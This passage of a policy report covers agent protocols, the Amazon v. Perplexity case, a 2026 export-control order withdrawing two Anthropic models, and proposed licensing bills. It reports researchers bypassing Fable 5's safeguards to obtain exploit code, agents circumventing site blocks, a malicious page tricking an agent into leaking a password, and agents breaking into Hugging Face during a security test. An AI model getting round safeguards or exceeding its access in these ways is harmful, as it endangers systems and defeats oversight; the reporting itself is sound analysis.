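| Listing tools | Application, airline | Airline, by leaving a tool out |
| Logging in | Airline | User, airline |
| Choosing a tool | Application, and the model's developer if it hosts the model | The same parties, and the user |
| Booking | Application, airline | Airline |
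| Paying | Airline, bank, card network | Bank, card network |

MCP requests don't pass through a central company, whereas every request on France's Minitel crossed the telephone company's network. Anthropic learns nothing about the booking unless the assistant runs on Claude, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to keep a log. The developer of a hosted model can see the most, because the list of tools and the search results are included in the model's prompt. If the user runs a downloaded model in her own application, the airline is the first outside party to see anything, and it sees only someone buying a ticket.

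### How competitors came to share it

A shared protocol reduces the number of separate pieces of software needed to connect 10 applications to 1,000 tools from as many as 10,000 to 1,010, one for each application and each tool. That saving gave Anthropic's competitors a reason to adopt MCP rather than ask toolmakers to support a rival version. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft followed that spring. Anthropic gave up little, since it earns its money from models and had never charged for connections.

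On 9 December 2025 Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports the Linux operating system. According to the protocol's announcement, MCP had 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits, the ready-made code that developers use to build clients and servers. By July 2026 monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems inflate download counts, as they do for open-weight models, so the increase doesn't mean that four times as many people use MCP.

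OpenAI and Block, the payments company behind Square, founded the organisation with Anthropic and contributed projects of their own. Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the founding statement, lists Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft as the other top-tier members. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that these eight members paid $350,000 each and received seats on the governing board. Second-tier membership costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for a shared seat. At those rates, the eight top-tier members and the 18 founding second-tier members would have paid $6.4 million in total.

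Another 18 companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Huawei, joined the second tier in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Four more joined in May, including the payments company Stripe (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). The foundation had more than 170 members by April (Ashley, *MCP Dev Summit 2026*, 2026).

The board controls the budget, membership and the choice of new projects, but the maintainers who ran MCP before the transfer still decide what goes into it, with the help of public proposals. The Linux Foundation owns the trademarks. A company that dislikes a decision can copy the published rules and develop its own version, although it would have to persuade others to use it.

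Nalley, who chairs the board and wrote *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), is a director at Amazon Web Services. Amazon helps pay for MCP, the main open protocol for agents, and supplies the chair of its foundation, yet it bars other companies' agents from its shop. These positions are compatible because MCP specifies how an agent makes a request but does not require anyone to grant it.

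### Agents that hire other agents and pay

A tool carries out one defined operation, whereas another agent can take on a goal, ask questions and report back hours later. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents work together this way, and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent that accepts work publishes a "card" with its skills and login instructions. The traveller's assistant could read the card of a hotel chain's agent, ask it for a quiet room near the conference centre, and answer its question about breakfast.

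Payment raises a different problem. If the assistant buys the wrong ticket, the bank needs to know what the customer approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, has her sign a "mandate", a digital record that nobody can alter without breaking the signature. When she is present, she signs the final basket. When she is away, she signs limits in advance, such as Lisbon, Friday and at most £200. A ticket for £240 would then visibly exceed her instructions. (Who pays for an agent's mistakes is a question of liability, which the mandate can inform but not settle.)

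OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month, so that ChatGPT could pass an order and a limited payment credential to a shop. In early 2026 Google added the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers a purchase from search to checkout. Rinehart reports in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (2026) that Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and that it works with MCP, A2A and AP2. The small payments that agents make to websites over x402 are usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

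### Proving which agent is asking

A browser sends each website its name in a line of text, and any program can copy the line that Chrome sends. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in 2025, replaces the name with a signature. The company that runs an agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The signature proves which company's agent sent the request, but it doesn't prove that the agent is honest or identify the person it works for.

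Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same method. Visa first vets the agent, whose signature then shows a shop whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. The signature works only for that shop and for a short time, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. The agent can also pass on details that let the shop recognise a returning customer. Mastercard has a similar programme called Agent Pay.

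In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and limit what they may do. NIST mostly writes voluntary guidance, so websites and agent developers could ignore any resulting guidance unless a law or contract required them to follow it.

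| Scheme | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools | In wide use |
| A2A | Lets agents give one another work | In use, mainly in business software |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, Universal Commerce Protocol | Let agents order from shops | In use with participating shops |
| AP2 | Records what the customer approved | Published, with trials by payment companies |
| x402 | Pays small sums for single requests | In use on a small scale |
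| Web Bot Auth | Identifies an agent's operator | In use by ChatGPT's agent and Cloudflare, ahead of a finished standard |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Identifies vetted agents to shops | Trials, with hundreds of purchases by December 2025 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Guidance for organisations | Proposed |

### Will agents dissolve walled gardens or belong to them?

Marro and Torr (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents make it pointless for a service to close itself off from others. Connecting two services used to take programmers weeks, and a dominant firm could prevent it by refusing to offer an API. A language model can now write the software that translates between two data formats. Where there is no API, an agent can click buttons and fill in forms on the web page as a person would. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent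 can do anything a human can do on a computer. A customer could then keep accounts with several rival services and move data among them, so the largest service would lose much of its power to lock customers in.

They concede that websites will try to block agents, for example with Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected bots through pages of nonsense. A malicious page may also trick an agent into revealing a password. Their most damaging concession is that an agent with enough users gives its owner bargaining power over the services it visits, and the owner may favour those that pay. Users would then be locked in to the agent instead of the shop.

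Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect roughly this to happen by default. Platform companies already have the users and data about how they work. They have invested billions in AI and want a return, and they can buy or undercut a small competitor. Firms such as OpenAI that challenge them mostly want to become platforms too. An agent that has spent years learning someone's tastes would be harder to leave than a website, and the company that owns it could steer purchases without showing the customer the alternatives.

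Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates" instead, which would represent only the user, as a lawyer represents a client, and could run on the user's hardware. They don't think the market will produce these on its own. They call for public access to computing power and to models that platforms don't own, for open standards, and for regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

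The two papers disagree more about who will control agents than about what agents can do. Marro and Torr's argument holds only if agents can get into closed services, and Kapoor and colleagues' holds only if users have few independent agents to choose from. A dispute over Amazon's shop has tested both conditions.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop covertly sending agents into Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify its agents and stop passing Comet off as Chrome. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has that user's permissions.

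Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's shop while the case continued (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order eight days later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

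On 4 August the appeal court overturned the order. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it a new question whether an agent that helps a user navigate a website is gaining unauthorised access to it. The answer depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never connect to Amazon's servers.

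The hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the customer using it is the one accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, the latest ruling in the case.

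The ruling is narrow. Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, adds that a company that does more of the work for its users could itself become the party accessing the site, though nobody has yet defined how much more it would have to do.

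Within days, Amazon took two steps that rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On Sunday, 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to exclude Amazon from the service. Customers saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted. On Monday, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeal court. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use these details without seeing them.

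Muse may also be in a weaker legal position than Comet. It runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta's machines load the pages. No court has ruled on this, but one that followed the August reasoning closely could find that Meta, unlike Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

### What the dispute did to the two arguments

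Marro and Torr were right about the technology. Amazon told the court that it had put up a technical barrier against Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity got around it within a day. Even with its heavy defences, Amazon needed a court order to keep the browser out. It did block Muse, at least at first, and traffic is easier to block when it comes from a competitor's data centres than from a customer's home. However capable agents become, Amazon can also close the accounts of customers who break its terms, though this is probably a last resort because it would lose sales.

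An agent shopping on Amazon also does less to free the customer than Marro and Torr suggest, because she still buys from Amazon. Amazon does lose her attention, however. It earned $68 billion from advertising the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent has no reason to spend time on sponsored products. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personal recommendations. If agents compared several shops before every purchase, sellers would have less reason to pay for a prominent place in any of them.

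The evidence on ownership favours Kapoor and colleagues. Meta owns Muse. Comet belongs to Perplexity, a much smaller company, but Perplexity's servers direct the shopping, so the customer can't check how the assistant chose a product. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. These companies are competing to stand between the customer and the seller, and none of their agents is the independent representative that Kapoor and colleagues had in mind.

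Such an agent is feasible. Block's contribution to the foundation, goose, is free software that runs an agent on the user's computer and connects it to tools through MCP. It could use an open-weight model. For now it mostly serves programmers. It would also face the same barriers at Amazon as Comet, but with no company behind it to pay for lawyers.

Most shops have taken neither side's position. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that eBay has banned agents that buy for customers, while Shopify requires a person to review each purchase and asks developers to use its own checkout. Walmart and Target helped Google write its protocol. A shop that uses an open protocol to share its catalogue with Google's agent can still refuse an agent from an unfamiliar company.

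### Four parties, four tests

A chokepoint needs few parties, which can see the conduct and refuse it, and users who can't cheaply go elsewhere.

| Party | Few? | Sees the conduct? | Refusal stops it? | Hard to go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of MCP servers | Fairly | Listings, not use | No | No |
| Issuer of agent identities | Possibly | Operator, not purpose | Only where sites require a signature | No, while agents can pose as browsers |
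| Website | No, except for rare goods | Visits and orders on its own pages | On its own pages | Rarely |
| Card network | Yes | Payer, payee and amount | For card payments | For most shoppers |

A registry can protect users who choose from its list by keeping dangerous servers off it. In September 2025 the security firm Koi found that postmark-mcp, an unofficial server for sending email, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. Its developer removed it from npm, the software library that distributed it, but copies already installed kept working. Someone who wants a harmful tool can bypass the registry by entering a server's address directly or writing their own server.

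The directories inside popular applications have more power. Developers build ChatGPT apps on MCP, but OpenAI reviews the apps it lists, and most users will never connect to anything else. This resembles Apple's App Store on top of the open internet, except that ChatGPT users can install another application on the same computer.

An identity issuer becomes powerful only if websites turn away agents without a recognised signature. Anyone can create keys for Web Bot Auth, so the power would belong to whoever keeps the list of accepted agents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, could have great influence in that role, as could Visa for shops. But signatures help websites trust honest agents more than they help catch malicious ones, which can leave out the signature and pretend to be a person using Chrome.

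Websites see the request in its final form and can refuse it, but a refusal usually applies only to that site. If one airline rejects a traveller's agent, the traveller can fly with another. Refusals are more effective when few firms sell the product. For instance, only a handful of companies make custom DNA, and if all of them checked their customers, an agent trying to buy it for harmful use would have few other places to go.

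Card networks come closest to passing all four tests, as the studies of spam found long before agents existed. But they can't tell an agent's purchase from one that a customer typed in unless the agent uses the new payment schemes. They also can't stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's network, because there is no purchase to refuse. Payments in digital currencies, such as those over x402, don't need a card network.

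### The price of making agents identify themselves

Shops have good reasons to want to know when an agent is visiting. Rinehart points out that a human shopper is slow, while someone can run many copies of an agent at once. A thousand copies that each open 5 pages a minute, as a person might, would open 300,000 an hour, which may overload a small shop's website. A shop that recognises the agent's operator can limit that operator's traffic or complain to the operator without blocking everyone.

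The loss of privacy depends on whom the signature names. If it names only the operator, millions of customers of one large company share the same key, and a website learns little about any of them. But someone who runs her own agent at home may be the only person who uses her key. The websites she visits could recognise it and compare their records, as if she carried a tracking cookie she couldn't delete. A rule meant for large companies would therefore expose the users of independent agents the most.

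The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas, whose proposal Rinehart summarises, would give people a right to use agents on any website if the agent meets four conditions. It must work through the user's own browser and login, act only at the user's direction, collect no more data than the purchase needs, and identify itself as acting for a specific user. The last condition goes further than identifying the agent, because it also names the user. That would reveal little at a checkout, where the shop needs a name and address anyway, but it would reveal more about someone whose agent is reading about an illness or comparing divorce lawyers. Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials, which would let an agent prove that it is within its visit limit without revealing who its user is.

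Identification also makes it easier to exclude competitors. Amazon has its own shopping assistant to promote, and an agent that announces itself as Muse is the easiest one to block. Amazon's spokesperson said that applications which buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Yet in January 2026 independent shops complained that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature had listed their products without asking them, and Amazon told them they could opt out. While Meta was refusing to take Amazon out of Muse, the European Commission was investigating Meta for restricting other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp.

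Fradkin and Imas's right of access would stop a shop from turning an agent away because it honestly identifies itself. Rinehart objects that it would override private contracts and force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled on a standard. He prefers to let the protocols compete. The risk is that lists of accepted agents will take shape in the meantime, and the companies best placed to write them already run the largest shops, networks and agents. A narrower rule could let a shop limit how many requests an agent makes and refuse agents that commit fraud, but forbid it from rejecting an identified agent merely because a competitor made it.

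## June 2026: a government order withdraws two hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can cut off every user at once, whereas a website can block an agent only from its own pages. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off all users of its two newest models. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### From release to return

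Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to all customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to point out flaws in software. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to government officials. Amazon acted as what Kraakman called a whistleblower, although it is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration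 asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to supply either model to any other country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. American export law treats anyone who is not a citizen or lawful permanent resident as foreign, so the order covered a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports a customer's claim that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

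Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. In 1995, CompuServe had similarly blocked newsgroups for all its members because it could not block them for its German members alone.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 from 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

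In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, in more than 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give officials early access to powerful models and their safeguards for testing before release, and to notify them quickly of serious bypasses. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic describes some of these commitments as existing work and others as its own proposals.

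### Does answering a prompt export a model?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. Her question goes to a server in the United States, which sends back a text answer. The model's weights never leave the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether Anthropic has exported anything to her.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the kind of notice Nvidia says it never received about Megaspeed. The Commerce Department can send one privately, without first publishing a rule and asking for comments. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

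Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against supplying military intelligence agencies in listed countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied them to every foreign person in the world, so even a hospital in an allied country needed a licence.

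The government could argue that Anthropic exports the weights, the answers or access to the running model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds that the weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly, and might exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

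The models' answers are a more promising legal basis for the government's order. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. But most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein says the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters did not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard essay adds that the letter named the two models, not any category of answer.

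That leaves remote access, but in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the customer receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The November rule on remote use of chips does not depend on that power, because it requires a licence for the chips themselves.

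A separate rule on "deemed exports" covers foreign users inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian colleague, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies only if the engineer reveals the technology, and the department said in 2016 that the possibility of access is not enough. People who chat with Fable 5 do not see its weights or code.

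The government would likely reply that distillation lets a competitor extract some of a model's abilities from its answers alone. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source from the object code, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. The distillation argument also has little to do with the weakness Amazon reported, and it would justify controlling almost any hosted model.

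Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a law on economic sanctions protects from such controls. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", although Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to step in.

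In a letter dated 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process that the law on emerging technology requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and who would decide when access could be restored.

### GLM-5.2 and the customers who switched

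On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights three days later under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to the order. Z.ai may have chosen the date or the advertising to suit the news, but it must have started building the model earlier, since training a large model takes much longer than a day. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls a Saturday launch unusual, but suggests that Z.ai was exploiting an earlier complaint that safeguards in Anthropic's models hindered AI researchers.

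Others advertised their independence from Washington more openly. The Japanese company Sakana AI promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

GLM-5.2 was a better substitute for Anthropic's older models than for Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Fable 5 scored 1,587 points on a test of writing business documents, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. By the usual formula for such ratings, a judge would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's work to GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time. A Claude customer could also move to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier.

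*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), one writer's study of traffic on OpenRouter, gives each developer's weekly share of the tokens in users' prompts:

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
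| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 37.9% | 43.1% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| All traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The study's figures don't establish its conclusion that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. MiniMax's share fell by 4.3 percentage points after the week of the order, more than Anthropic's 3.1. The five Chinese developers together had 66.8 percent before Fable 5's release and 65.8 percent at the end of June, so GLM-5.2 may have taken most of its traffic from other Chinese models. Anthropic handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week and 5.6 trillion in the last, when its best model was switched off.

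Z.ai also already had traffic in early June, but the table seems to count only GLM-5.2. The study's daily figures put the older GLM-5.1 at about 63 billion tokens a day then, or nearly 2 percent of all traffic, so Z.ai's actual share grew from about 2 to 7 percent.

American companies had been moving to Chinese models for months. Quartz (2026) reports that these models received 4.5 percent of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and more than 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent. By mid-July the share reached a record 58 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The order may have contributed to that last rise, but Fable 5 was available again by then and price was also drawing customers away. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive talked about the savings.

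Payment records show even less of a shift. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, found that 42.4 percent of its customers paid Anthropic in June, 1.4 percentage points more than in May. That month, 5.8 percent of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms offering open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Nearly all of the businesses using these platforms also paid Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. In July, Anthropic's share rose again, to 43.5 percent, and the platforms' share rose to 6.1 percent.

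These figures count customers, so they would miss a company that kept its subscription but used Claude less. A Financial Times article, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and has since recovered. Demand for Fable 5 was lower than the alarm over its withdrawal suggested. In its first month back, the model accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, a share that Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes to the model's high price.

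Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything that depended on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would probably do much more damage and send more customers elsewhere.

### Arguments over the order

The case for the order starts with Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic says it does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so someone who got past all of them would have the same abilities. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the government used export controls only after a request had failed.

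Anthropic says the bypass reached only routine defensive work. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June. By then it had given the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so if these tests are right, attackers could still download a model with every capability described in Amazon's report.

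The tests can't rule out that a wider bypass would have followed, and Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually. But every developer's safeguards carry the same risk, and the government did not impose export controls on GPT-5.5.

The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that export controls work only when there is a physical object to track. Inspectors can look for a chip by its serial number, but an AI account may require little more than an email address. A user can hide their location with a VPN, and an American can forward answers to a friend abroad. The argument holds for orders that single out one group, but a hosted model is easier to control than chips when an order covers everyone, as Anthropic showed by turning off two models worldwide in a few hours.

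A company that already knew its customers could have complied more narrowly, but identity checks like those OpenAI runs for its hacking tools would not have been enough, because Legion is an American customer whose foreign employees type some of the prompts. Checking every employee of every business customer would take months and require collecting a great deal of personal data.

The government also had gentler options, such as asking Anthropic to send all security questions to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Anthropic's system already did this with requests it blocked. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to defend their systems, and the first to regain access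 waited two weeks.

Critics also objected to the procedure. The think tank CEPA points out that the US and British governments had both tested Fable 5 before its release, and that the Commerce Department then acted within a day of a complaint from one company. The department published neither its evidence nor its criteria. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. These events don't prove that the order was a punishment, but without published criteria the government had little to show that it wasn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

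The damage to trust abroad is harder to measure than the loss of service. In India, Kohli took the order as proof that countries need their own AI (*The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser point to national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Alibaba's Qwen, but both countries had chosen Qwen before June. Théodore Christakis, a law professor based in France, thinks the security concern may have been legitimate and rejects the idea that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe (*The Anthropic episode*). This may not reassure a European bank that depends on an American model, since it would lose the model whatever Washington's motive.

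No comparable order could withdraw GLM-5.2. Z.ai has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, yet American companies use the model through other hosts or on their own machines. The government could forbid American hosts from offering it, but could not recall copies already downloaded.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department eased the order on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for the limit after seeing what the model could do. OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

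Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, whereas OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access, and had ruled out compulsory licences. A request is hard to refuse two weeks after a competitor has lost its best models, so whether cooperation was voluntary may have mattered less to OpenAI than to a court. The difference from Anthropic's case mattered more to customers, because nobody lost a model they were already using while GPT-5.6 was delayed. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, after a 13-day delay.

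## July to December 2026: proposals to license, audit and hold liable

No law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The executive order of 2 June only set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December the practice had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's approach as in effect a licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SI Force, a White House body, has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

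Officials can change such arrangements without a vote in Congress, and a developer that disagrees has no clear rule to cite in court. Three bills would replace these arrangements with statutory rules. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who tests the models and how much a developer must prove before a release.

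### Three bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these proposals, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who published an outline on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release that Targeted News Service carried.

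| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What a model must meet | Safety standards set by the government | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| How the government can block it | An order from the Commerce Secretary | Withholding approval | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, in the July version |

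SAFE is the strictest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and before its public release. A check only at public release may come too late for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which agents carried out during one of OpenAI's own security tests. SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

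Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that a closed model had on the day SAFE became law would be available in a downloadable model 11 to 14 months before most of the rules applied.

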